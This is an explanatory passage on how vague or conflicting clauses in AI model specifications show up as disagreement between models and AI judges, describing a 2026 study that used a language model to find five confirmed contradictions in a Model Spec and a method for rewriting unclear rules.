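When clauses were vague, models gave different answers, and each could defend its own. Asked whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, although the specification told both to be objective.

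The three AI judges also disagreed, with each pair reaching the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example for teaching. One judge approved the answer, but another found a violation because it had no disclaimer about financial advice. A test score therefore depends partly on how the judge reads the clause.

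Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a bad rule, since models also differ in training and ability. If every model resolves a contradiction the same way, a test for disagreement won't reveal it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the text itself in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model compare related rules of equal rank, because the document already settles conflicts between ranks. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, no answer could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document resolved the problem.

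The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Without those conditions, it reported 221, of which only three were real. The reviewers found that exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document resolved most of the apparent contradictions.

One of the five confirmed conflicts concerns translation. Under one rule, the model should add no comments to text that another program will process. Under another, it should point out false premises. Suppose a developer wants an automatic translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model breaks the first rule if it adds a warning and the second if it doesn't. Two versions of a model could easily behave differently here, and whether either passed would depend on which rule the test covered. The researchers reported all five conflicts to OpenAI, whose developers responded positively and began discussing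 them.

Disagreements between models can also help people repair the rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes giving real conversations to models from several companies, tracing their disagreements to a particular clause, and drafting new wording for a person to accept or reject. The bank could try this with `AGENTS.md` by giving three companies' agents the same awkward task and rewriting any line they interpret differently. This method would still miss a line that all three misread in the same way.
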